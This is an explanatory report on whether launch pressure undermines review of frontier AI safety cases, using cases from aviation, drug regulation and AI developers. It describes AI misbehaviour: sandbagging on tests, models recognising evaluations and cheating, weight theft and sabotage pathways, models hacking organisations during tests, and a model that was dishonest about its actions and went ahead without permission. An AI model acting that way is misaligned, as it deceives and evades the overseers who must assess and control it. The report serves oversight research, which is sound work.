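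For the FDA's vaccine reviewers in 2020, waiting had much worse consequences. Covid-19 had killed more than 200,000 Americans by October, and President Trump wanted a vaccine before the election on 3 November. On 6 October, the FDA published emergency authorization guidance that asked companies to follow trial participants for a median of at least two months after the last dose, because most serious reactions to vaccines appear within about six weeks. The White House had held up the guidance for two weeks, and Trump called it a "political hit job".

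The FDA kept to the requirement. Pfizer announced on 9 November that its vaccine worked, applied on 20 November once it had enough follow-up data, and received authorization on 11 December. The requirement therefore delayed the application by at most 11 days. Even that delay mattered, because more than 1,000 Americans were dying of Covid-19 every day.

The reviewers had set their standard before anyone knew the trial results, so they could not have tailored it to one company's data. NASA's managers, by contrast, first heard of Thiokol's temperature limit the night before the launch. The FDA's request also had an end date, and an outside committee was due to discuss the evidence in public. Nine manufacturers had also helped by promising in September not to seek approval without evidence of safety from large trials, so none of them could gain much by attacking the FDA for asking for it.

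### Does a public row make reviewers more careful?

Urgency leaves less time for a review, whereas controversy changes who is watching the review and what people think of anyone who objects. Either can occur without the other. The Challenger conference was urgent but private, so it isn't evidence of how a public dispute affects reviewers.

*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews many psychology experiments on people who know they will have to justify a judgement. People think more carefully and self-critically if they learn, before making up their minds, that they must explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. If they know the audience's views, they tend to shift towards them. If they have already committed themselves, they mostly look for reasons they were right.

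Public criticism could therefore help or harm, depending on when it begins. A chief executive who hears it before she announces a launch may read the safety case more closely, but one who hears it after the announcement may defend her decision. The exercise on the launch decision would probably miss this defensiveness, because its players haven't publicly promised anything.

Publicity can also push a regulator to approve a product faster. *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (Carpenter, 2002) found that, among about 450 drugs, the FDA was quicker to approve those for diseases with more media coverage and wealthier patient organizations. The people behind that attention mostly wanted treatments, so the result is weak evidence about drugs whose safety was in dispute.

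Controversy may also make people judge an objection by who is making it. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested a related effect in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. They showed 1,111 Americans a small table of numbers, telling some that it came from a skin-cream trial and others that it was about a ban on carrying guns. People who were good with numbers read the skin-cream table much more accurately than others. They read the gun table much more accurately mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. People could misread an AI model's test results in the same way once they associate caution with one party or company. This was a risk in the argument over Fable 5 in June 2026, because Anthropic and the administration had already fallen out.

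An objection that looks partisan can still succeed. Trump treated the two-month rule as an attack on his campaign, but he didn't get it withdrawn. Republicans on the House committee called the 737 MAX report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly, but also said that Congress would work with the FAA on safety concerns. Before the end of 2020, Congress passed a bipartisan law that tightened aircraft certification. The crashes had made it hard to deny that something was wrong. Before an accident, an objector has only a forecast, which is much easier to dismiss as politics.

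### Do safety cases encourage reviewers to see what they expect?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the problem starts with a safety case's purpose, which is to show that a system is safe. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people with this goal will look for supporting evidence and give too little weight to the rest, a tendency known as confirmation bias. Engineers already try to design safe systems, so a safety team with the same goal will mostly repeat what the designers have thought of. Leveson wants safety engineers to try to show how the system could cause an accident.

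Confirmation bias is easy to produce in a laboratory. In an experiment that Peter Wason published in 1960, students had to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6 by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed a rule such as "even numbers going up by two", proposed sets that fit their guess, and were told each time that the set followed the actual rule. That rule was any three increasing numbers, and only 6 of the 29 students found it without first announcing a wrong one. To discover their mistake, students had to propose a set that did not fit their guess, such as 1, 2, 3.

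Defenders of safety cases accept much of this diagnosis. Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable" despite what he found in the Nimrod inquiry. He passes on a list of common traps by Tim Kelly, a specialist in safety arguments at the University of York. In one, an organization finds someone to write the safety case but nobody with the skill to challenge it. In another, complicated diagrams make writers and readers overconfident. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename the documents "risk cases" so that writers would address how to control dangers without assuming that the system was safe.

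Feakins and colleagues point out that the Ministry of Defence later rejected risk cases. They recommend instead that AI developers start the safety case early, because engineers who list hazards during the design don't yet have a finished product to defend. They see a similar worry in criticism from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that AI developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risks, gathered throughout development.

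This reply is more convincing for aircraft than for an AI model whose developer writes the safety case in the last weeks before launch. By then, the company has a model to sell and probably a date to meet, so Leveson's objection applies fully. But her alternative doesn't remove the problem. After engineers have looked for ways to cause an accident, someone still has to decide whether they looked hard enough, and that person may want the launch to go ahead. The Nimrod example doesn't show who is right, because the people who wrote and checked its safety case did almost everything wrong.

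Experiments could settle whether urgent deadlines make reviewers miss more flaws, but few have tested how well reviewers find flaws in complete safety cases, and none seems to have varied the deadline. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) reports faulty reasoning in safety arguments from real projects. The researchers did not plant the flaws, so their work can't show what share a reviewer would miss.

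Medical journals have tested their reviewers more directly. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) inserted eight weaknesses into a research paper and sent it to reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. The 221 who sent back a review found two of the weaknesses on average, and 16% found none. Asking them to sign their reviews did not change how many they found. These reviewers were unpaid volunteers, so professional safety reviewers with more time might do better. But the volunteers were not under pressure to approve the paper quickly, as safety reviewers may be when a launch is urgent.

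If each reviewer has a one-in-four chance of noticing a particular flaw, as those figures suggest, four reviewers have about a 68% chance that at least one of them will notice it, assuming they make their mistakes independently. Four reviewers who all start out believing the system is safe may do little better than one. BAE, the ministry and QinetiQ each had a chance to question the Nimrod's open hazards, but all three believed the aircraft was safe, which made the extra checks much less useful than they looked.

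## How well do the safety arguments for current AI models stand up to outside review?

Outsiders have examined at least two published safety arguments for frontier models in detail. Six reviewers found serious gaps in Google DeepMind's case that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't scheme. METR disputed parts of Anthropic's argument about sabotage by Claude Opus 4 but accepted its conclusion. Both reviews came out after the models were in use, too late to delay either launch.

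### The argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't scheme

Google DeepMind claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. This spared the company from having to show that the model's aims were good, which is much harder. The argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled people and situational awareness, a basic grasp of what it is and what circumstances it is in.
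2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

The company based the first step on published research and its own analysis of threats. For the second, it tested the model on tasks meant to stand in for the two abilities. The argument holds only if both steps are right, so someone who is 80% confident in the first and 95% confident in the second, with independent doubts about each, should be only 76% confident in the whole argument. If the argument fails, the model might still be harmless, but the company would need another reason to think so.

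The six reviewers had backgrounds in safety engineering, machine learning and AI governance, and each worked on the review for about a day a week over three months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how they applied Assurance 2.0, a method that John Rushby and review co-author Robin Bloomfield developed. A safety case passes under this method only if no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion.

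Reviewers using Assurance 2.0 first establish what the main claim means and which decision it should support. They then check that an argument connects each claim to its evidence and look for defeaters, or reasons to doubt the argument, at every step. They ask whether the evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. Finally, they write counter-cases, structured arguments that the safety case fails.

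To offset the authors' confirmation bias, the reviewers tried to show that the system wasn't safe, as Leveson recommends. This approach works well for finding faults but less well for estimating how dangerous the model is.

### What the reviewers doubted

The reviewers' first difficulty was working out exactly what DeepMind was claiming. The company hadn't defined "severe harm" in the safety case, and elsewhere it had written that society should decide which harms count as severe. The reviewers defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also couldn't tell whether the claim covered only the language model or also the tools, memory and guardrails that might surround it. DeepMind had limited the case to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

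These gaps affect the risk directly. A model that helps a few researchers write code can do much less damage than one that helps maintain Android or Google Search. Tests of a model without tools are also weaker evidence about the same model with tools.

The reviewers then disputed the first step of the argument. DeepMind had reasoned that people under normal oversight can't cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally stealthy, so a model under similar oversight would need the same skill. The reviewers gave two examples of severe harm that required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460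 million.

CrowdStrike is the stronger example, because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion. Both were accidents, so they are weaker evidence about deliberate sabotage. But DeepMind's premise covered anything a person might do under normal oversight, so one clear exception is enough to refute it. The company had said "threat modelling and examples" supported this premise, but the reviewers found only a short comparison with human employees. DeepMind could probably repair the premise by limiting it to deliberate harm and describing the oversight that would prevent such harm.

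In one rebuttal of a safety argument, the reviewers argued that overseeing employees is a poor guide to overseeing AI. A model can work faster than people can check, and many copies of it can make the same mistake. Tired or hurried staff may also come to trust the model's output too readily.

The evidence for the second step was better but still limited. The reviewers graded it in words because they thought numerical estimates would be too subjective. They found moderate support for the claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's particular tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack stealth or situational awareness in real use.

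The grade was lower partly because DeepMind hadn't ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. This is a particular problem for an argument that relies on two sets of tests, because sandbagging could spoil both. If each set has a 10% chance of missing an ability that the model has, and the two fail independently, the chance that both miss it is 1%. If sandbagging would spoil both together, that chance could be as high as 10%. The reviewers also thought the stealth tests overlapped more than their number suggested.

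DeepMind had listed several defeaters and said that its argument would hold in the near future despite them. It did not estimate how likely they were or explain why the remaining risk was acceptable. The reviewers still praised the document as unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing a model, and they attributed its gaps to the state of the field. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, though they didn't know whether anyone had used it to make one. If DeepMind meant it only as research, many of the missing parts are much easier to excuse.

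### Which decisions the safety case can support

The review suggests these limits on how far a decision-maker could rely on the safety case:

| Decision | Support from the safety case |
| --- | --- |
| Treat the model as poor at the tasks DeepMind tested | Moderate |
| Let a small team use it | Weak, until DeepMind specifies the tools and oversight |
| Use it throughout Google | Very weak, because behavioural tests alone can't justify such a critical use |
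| Rule out harm from human misuse or honest mistakes | None, since the case appears to cover only misalignment |
| Keep relying on the case as models improve | None, until DeepMind says what would invalidate it |

The last limit may be the most important for a company that releases models every few months. DeepMind's testing policy assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular test will also lack the dangerous ability. But developers are trying to improve some of these abilities, such as a model's understanding of its situation, because they make the model more useful. Google has since disclosed that Gemini hacked three companies in May 2026. This is a reason not to extend an argument about severe harm from Gemini 2.5 Pro to later models without new evidence, though it doesn't refute the argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself.

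The reviewers would also have wanted evidence about the organization, such as how it finds hazards and controls changes. Makers of aircraft and medical devices have to provide this kind of evidence as well as test results.

### Why Anthropic abandoned its first plan

Anthropic's roughly 60-page report on Claude Opus 4 argues that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage, such as tampering with safety experiments, stealing its own weights or distorting government decisions. Bowman (2025) explains in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that Anthropic called the document a "risk report" rather than a safety case because safety cases in other industries rest on decades of failure statistics, which AI developers don't have.

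The team had planned three largely independent arguments. The first was that the model wasn't capable of catastrophic sabotage, which had become doubtful because current models can do "a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitors them. The second was that the model wasn't inclined to sabotage anything. Bowman finds this almost convincing, but his team couldn't rule out that an unusual conversation might occasionally push the model out of its normal character. The third was that Anthropic would notice an attempt and stop it in time, but neither Anthropic nor any other frontier developer had all the monitoring infrastructure needed to make that convincing.

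DeepMind's claim about ability can still be true, because it assumes that people are watching the model. But the argument therefore depends heavily on that oversight, which makes the lack of a description of it a more serious gap.

Anthropic's team replaced the three arguments with nine pathways to catastrophe, each beginning with a critical action by the model. It defended a few dozen small claims about the model's behaviour and the company's safeguards, then wrote a couple of pages on each pathway, explaining why those claims implied that the risk was low.

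This structure ties the argument to what the company actually does, but it depends on a good list of pathways. Because the risks add up, keeping the total below 1% would limit each of nine equally likely pathways to about 0.11%, with no allowance for a tenth that nobody thought of. The team revised its list repeatedly until it was fairly confident that ruling out those nine would rule out sabotage more broadly.

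Most of the recent work went into finding out who would see it if the model did something strange, whom they would tell and how quickly anyone would respond, which meant talking to hundreds of people. The team discovered that a file-permissions problem nobody had been tracking mattered in two or three pathways. Whatever one thinks of the report's conclusion, writing the report uncovered a fault that Anthropic could fix.

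### Why the reviewers agreed with Anthropic anyway

Two groups reviewed the report. Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team worked separately from the authors but had access to the same information. It checked the facts, did its own analysis of many of the results and wrote a critique. METR, which had no financial relationship with Anthropic, received a less redacted version than the public did and could request information from many parts of the company. According to Bowman, the internal team disagreed with some of the framing and METR disagreed with some details, but both accepted that the risk was very low.

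He did not list the individual disputes in his talk, but the report's structure may explain why they needn't change the conclusion. If three independent safeguards block a pathway and each would fail 10% of the time, all three would fail together 0.1% of the time. A reviewer who thinks one of them would fail half the time gets 0.5%, five times higher but still low. Disagreement matters more for DeepMind's argument, because a reviewer who rejects either step has to reject the whole argument.

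The two outside reviews also asked different questions:

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside reviewers | Six-person team | METR |
| Access | Public documents and a clarification of the main claim | Less redacted report and information from inside the company |
| Main question | Does the argument meet the standards of safety engineering? | Are the facts right, and is the risk as low as Anthropic claims? |
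| Answer | No, it has important gaps | Yes, despite some disputed details |

An argument can fail the first test even if its conclusion is true. METR's agreement therefore supports the claim that Opus 4 posed little risk of sabotage more strongly than it supports the rigor of Anthropic's safety case. It is also stronger evidence than the internal team's agreement because METR's staff don't work for Anthropic, though both groups depended on the company for their information.

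Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 but didn't publish the report until that autumn, after about six months of work. Bowman expected later reports to be faster, and Anthropic committed to writing one for every future model that advances the frontier. Anthropic will need those reports because the conclusion about Opus 4 doesn't cover its successors. By July 2026, other Claude models had hacked three organizations during tests.

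### When testers get days

Complaints about short testing periods go back to at least 2024. In July of that year, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date. The company said it had not cut corners. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that testers sometimes had only days to examine OpenAI's latest models, compared with months previously. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities emerged only two months into testing.

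By July 2026, outside evaluators were making similar complaints about frontier developers in general. Some told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that they now had days instead of weeks to test a model before its release. Researchers often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limit, so they couldn't run large tests even in the time they had.

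With more testing time, evaluators can do more runs and may think of better tests. If a model fails to take over a mock network in all of 200 runs, its true success rate is probably below 1.5%, at 95% confidence. If evaluators only have time for ten runs and the model fails in all of them, the rate could be as high as 26% at the same confidence level.

The value of thinking time is harder to measure, but an invented example shows how much it could matter. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a serious fault, and a team would need four weeks on average to find it, with the same chance of success each day. If the team finds nothing, the remaining risk depends on how long it looked:

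| Time spent testing | Chance of finding a real fault | Remaining risk if the team finds nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 days | 10% | 4.5% |
| 1 week | 22% | 3.9% |
| 4 weeks | 63% | 1.9% |
| 12 weeks | 95% | 0.3% |

With a break-even risk of 2.4%, the hypothetical chief executive could release the model after four weeks of clean results but not after one. A developer could report that "external testers found no serious problems" in either case, so it should also publish how long the testers had and what they could use.

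More time won't help if the tests are the wrong kind. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that models increasingly cheat and recognize when they are being evaluated. Hard tests are also expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a harder cybersecurity test would require him to buy details of unpublished software flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

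Chan attributes much of the problem to companies giving access voluntarily, which means evaluators "have to stay on their good side". An evaluator who needs an invitation to test the next model has a reason to accept a short deadline for this one, and perhaps to word criticism gently.

Reviewing the argument takes time too. The team that examined DeepMind's safety case spent about four person-months on a single round. Finishing that work in five working days would have required about 17 people full time, and some of the steps can't run in parallel. The reviewers acknowledged this problem and left open whether a faster review was possible. If they had been in closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information. That would have saved them some time but added a wait for the company's answers.

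OpenAI has recently offered much longer access. On 16 November 2026, it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models from inside the company. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised.

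Apollo can publish its findings even if they are unfavourable, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, so readers should at least see where its conclusions are weaker.

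### Have developers answered the safety engineers?

In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues argued that the long history of safety cases in dangerous industries supports using them for AI only if developers also adopt the methods that made them work there. One published template supports the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack with evidence, but with no argument for why that evidence is enough. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case found similar faults in how it connected claims to evidence. Feakins and colleagues also criticized proposals to write separate safety cases for different stages, such as pretraining, because a decision at one stage affects the risks at the next.

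Events in summer 2026 considerably strengthened their criticism. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, which a safety case for public release would not have covered. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued afterwards that a capable misaligned model would do harm during training or internal tests, so evaluators should examine models before they are finished.

OpenAI moved some way towards this position on 28 September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run could continue. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge as models improve.

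The documents would cover three technical safeguards: training that discourages misaligned behaviour, environments that contain the model, and monitoring that catches what gets through. Developers would also track whether the model recognizes tests, and set levels at which such behaviour blocks further progress. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the approval process would work:

- Another member of staff writes a dissent that looks for holes in the safety case and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
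- The senior leaders who review the case include a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
- Auditors get enough access to check whether the argument is valid.
- If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, a plan for pausing every affected run takes effect immediately.
- A run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time.

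These guidelines address several faults that reviewers found in DeepMind's case. The dissent resembles a counter-case, and the rule about new problems works somewhat like an expiry condition. But the reviewers with a veto are all senior employees of the developer. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would extend the veto to the board and technical staff. He also worries about relying on a list of known risks, a concern that applies equally to Anthropic's nine pathways. Even if OpenAI carried out the whole plan, he doubts it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, though he thinks it would be far better than current practice.

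OpenAI's September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. That is close to the division into stages that the safety engineers had criticized. By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and begun requiring a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and from there to release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company says it relies more on containment during training and more on alignment once a model has wider access. This is much closer to assurance throughout a model's life, but outsiders need to read a complete safety case before they can judge whether the arguments have improved too.

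### Greenblatt's forecast

Greenblatt agreed in 2025 that a sound safety case would be valuable but doubted that companies would produce one in time. He had in mind a demanding standard, such as an argument that the company had less than a 0.25% chance of causing an existential catastrophe over its lifetime. If companies built AI within four years that outperformed top human experts at almost all intellectual work, he thought they had less than a 20% chance of meeting that standard.

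He had two main reasons. The company would have to protect the model's weights against the highest-priority operations of the most capable governments. It would also have to show that the model wasn't scheming. Greenblatt thought that even very favourable evidence, which he considered unlikely to emerge, might leave him with a 3% probability of scheming. The company would then have to reduce the risk by a factor of about 12. Better monitoring might help, but he thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that it couldn't feasibly achieve even a tenfold reduction.

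He also predicted that no company would stop on its own just because it couldn't make such an argument. The pause might have to last for years, and a company that stopped would fall too far behind to influence the others. He didn't always want a relatively careful company to stop, since it might use its models to reduce the danger from less careful companies.

Greenblatt's forecast has held up well so far, though the four years don't end until 2029. In July 2026, OpenAI couldn't keep its own models inside a test environment, which is easier than keeping out the best government hackers. Anthropic's authors avoided the term "safety case" for the reason he would expect, and the company later dropped its unconditional promise to pause. In August, OpenAI did put its largest training run on hold to gather "more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts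 major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). But the hold was short, and Greenblatt had expected companies to spend a little time on safety delays.

He seems too pessimistic about what tests can achieve. He worried that people were designing tests that wouldn't change anyone's decision even if they revealed danger. But OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after it scored worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. thezvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was less honest about what it had done and more willing to go ahead without permission. The example is imperfect, because Altman described the decision as normal business and said the model wouldn't have been good for users.

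Greenblatt also wrote that few companies had publicly suggested that slowing down for safety could ever be right. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have since said it could be. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that all developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. It gave the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). This supports Greenblatt's view that one company can't wait for long on its own. A binding standard could make longer waits possible, but developers would still have to work out how to rule out scheming.

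Anthropic's report partly follows Greenblatt's advice to concentrate on collecting evidence, even though it argues for a reassuring conclusion.

### Has urgency led anyone to approve a flawed AI safety case?

Neither published review shows that a deadline influenced a decision to release a model. DeepMind's safety case had serious flaws, but the reviewers couldn't establish that anyone had used it to approve Gemini 2.5 Pro, let alone that a deadline had influenced the approval. Anthropic published its report months after releasing Opus 4, so the report can't have been the basis for that launch.

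The account of GPT-4o's testing is closer to evidence that time pressure led a developer to approve a bad safety argument. Employees described a fixed launch date and a hurried week of safety tests, but they weren't describing a safety case, and a rushed test can still reach the right conclusion. The complaints of July 2026 show that evaluators had too little time, but they don't show that a developer approved a specific bad argument as a result.

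There is no documented example of urgency causing people to approve a faulty AI safety case, so the claim that it does is an inference from aviation, spaceflight and drug regulation. The inference is plausible because AI developers often write their own safety arguments, set their own launch dates and control outside testers' access. The lack of a documented example is only weak evidence against it, because to recognize one, an outsider would need the safety case the decision-makers used, any objections they received, and their deadline.

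## What makes a decision less sensitive to pressure?

Pressure can change a decision without changing anyone's mind about the model. A manager can lower the standard after seeing the results, cut a review short to meet a launch date, or withhold an objection from the person who decides. No single safeguard prevents all three, so a company probably needs several.

### Setting the standard before the results arrive

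Before running a test, a developer can write down which results would stop the launch. In the invented case nobody did, so the safety team and the outside tester argued about the three successes after seeing them. Suppose the company had agreed to stop if the model took over the mock network in two or more of the 40 runs. A model with a true success rate of 7.5% would trigger this rule about 81% of the time, and one with a rate of 1% would trigger it about 6% of the time. The three successes would have stopped Tuesday's launch, and the safety team would have had to ask openly for an exception on the grounds of the stray password.

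The best evidence for this arrangement is the FDA's two-month rule for Covid-19 vaccines, which the agency kept despite pressure from the White House. This is only one case, and the FDA had legal authority.

A company can get around a limit it set itself by making a trivial change and testing again. A model with a 7.5% success rate would get under the limit at least once in three tests about 46% of the time, so the rule has to count every run. The company can also rewrite the rule. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish thresholds, but both began revising their frameworks in 2026. Thezvi says Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law and keeps a separate policy of its own. Applying any rule change only to the next model would partly solve this problem.

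### A review that a launch date can't shorten

A minimum review period would start when outside evaluators have the finished model and the complete safety case, and the company couldn't announce a launch date until the period ended. This would address the complaints of testers who had only days to examine a model. The right length depends on how quickly the evaluators find faults. In the earlier example of a team that needs four weeks on average to find a serious fault, the remaining risk falls to the break-even level after about three weeks without finding one.

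Evidence from drug approvals indirectly supports guaranteeing reviewers a minimum amount of time, because medicines that the FDA approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later. But those deadlines set a maximum review time, and a guaranteed minimum might not help if reviewers leave the work to the last few days.

A developer could get around a fixed review period by handing over an early version and continuing to change it. To prevent this, the period could restart whenever the model changes, as the FDA's did each time Frances Kelsey declared the thalidomide application incomplete. No large developer is publicly known to have promised evaluators a fixed number of days before every release. Anthropic's 14-day trial wait is not such a promise, because it doesn't delay a release.

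### Someone who can refuse

A launch decision is less sensitive to pressure when a named person can veto the launch. That person should not be responsible for sales or the schedule. Thiokol's engineers could object to the Challenger launch, but their managers could overrule them. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 would give a veto to each of several senior leaders before a reinforcement learning run.

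Giving more people a veto catches more flawed launches but also stops more sound ones. Suppose three people judge independently, and each would veto a flawed launch half the time and a sound one 10% of the time. If one veto is enough to stop a launch, they would stop about 88% of flawed launches and 27% of sound ones. A company that loses more than a quarter of its sound launches will be tempted to appoint more agreeable people. Colleagues who depend on the same employer and own its shares also may not judge independently.

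Kelsey's refusal held partly because the law and her superiors supported her. A safety chief whom the chief executive can dismiss has neither protection. The board could reserve the power to dismiss the safety chief and require a written reason for overruling the safety chief's veto.

### Evaluators with desks inside the company

Evaluators who work inside a developer could see what outsiders can't, including the objections decision-makers received and the deadline they faced. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) that these evaluators should be able to watch models develop during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to employees.

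Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems much like that of the company's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

| Level | What evaluators can examine | What they can publish |
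| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow | One defined question | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Intermediate | More information | Their findings, with redactions they can publicly challenge |
| Employee-like | Most internal systems that risk assessors use | Much the same as at the intermediate level |

METR has employee-like access. SecureBio has narrow access and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

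Some evidence suggests that this kind of access works. METR could check facts inside Anthropic when it reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4, and METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot. But neither review is known to have delayed a launch. Evaluators may find it much harder to publish bad news when a trillion-dollar company has customers waiting.

The most obvious weakness is that evaluators may not be independent. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the developer they assess, but the developer still chooses them. CNA reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic later became more open. Funding also affects evaluators' independence. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August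 2026, so it can probably afford to lose Anthropic's invitation. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, which gives Accenture more reason to protect the relationship. Anthropic acknowledges that the field has no settled system for funding such work and no standards for access or reporting.

Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, but Krell points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. But more evaluators would give thieves more targets. METR had two security incidents in 2026, one involving a stolen access key for public models, though it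 believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, which pledged to match Anthropic's commitment, has announced that evaluators can stop a launch. The protection evaluators provide therefore depends on when they report, since a critical report that appears a month after release can influence only the next decision.

### Dissent that reaches the decision-maker

Evaluators will miss some problems that staff already know about. A protected route lets an employee put an objection directly to the person who decides, requires a written answer and forbids retaliation. Delivering the objection might sometimes be enough alone, as the Challenger commission's findings suggest and the warning about Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed.

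The written dissent in OpenAI's guidelines guarantees that somebody looks for flaws, but nobody may take the criticisms seriously if they come from a person whose job is to object. People who weren't asked to dissent also need to be able to submit one.

Anthropic staff can take concerns to METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the company encourages employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. METR also wants developers to allow private interviews, because an employee may say less with a manager in the room. Legal protection would help people whose employer ignores their concerns. A bill introduced in Congress in April 2026 includes support for AI whistleblowers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

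### When staged release turns into slow approval

A staged release makes caution easier because the chief executive doesn't have to choose between launching to everyone and not launching at all. It can also be informative, as OpenAI found when its staff used the long-running model under supervision. OpenAI has also staged the releases of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic staged the release of Mythos.

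But a company can use a staged release to approve a model it would have struggled to approve all at once. Each extension looks small, and customers come to depend on the model, until refusing wider access would amount to a recall. From the start, OpenAI treated the limited preview of GPT-5.6 as a route to a wider release.

An uneventful first stage can also be falsely reassuring. If the danger comes from criminals and only vetted security firms have access, it is almost no evidence of safety, however long it lasts. To learn more about the risk, the company has to give the vetted users a task, such as trying to break into their own networks with the model. It can also end access on a fixed date unless someone decides to renew it, so that the first stage doesn't gradually become approval by default.

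### Does the chief executive understand what she is approving?

A company could adopt all of these arrangements and its chief executive could still sign a safety case she doesn't understand. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argue that this risk is growing. Reviewers are under pressure to work faster, and AI can now write documents that look coherent even if nobody has understood the subject. In August 2026 they proposed that decision-makers show they understand four things:

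- the claims, argument and evidence for safety
- the system and the setting in which people will use it
- the decision itself, including what follows if it is wrong
- why this is the right decision to be making, compared with the alternatives

A decision-maker who doesn't consider alternatives fails altogether. For example, a chief executive might know everything about a launch planned for Tuesday but never have asked whether a release to security firms would be better.

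For each of the four, she has to demonstrate five abilities. Applied to the argument for safety, they might look like this:

| Ability | What she should be able to do |
| --- | --- |
| Reason | Trace how 40 runs on a mock network support a claim about real ones |
| Explain | Put the argument to the outside tester in her own words |
| Predict | Say what happens to the argument if customers' networks contain stray passwords |
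| Challenge | Suggest a way the argument could fail |
| Revise | Say how the safety case would have to change to support a launch, and whether that is feasible |

The decision-maker may rely on experts for parts of the argument she can't reconstruct, if she can say why she trusts them. She also keeps a list of what she doesn't understand, noting how much of each item she grasps and whether her decision depends on it. If she needs only the misuse filter's measured error rate, she doesn't have to know how the filter works. But if the launch relies on the filter covering requests in other languages and she doesn't know whether it does, she must find out, give a good reason for trusting someone else's answer, or not decide.

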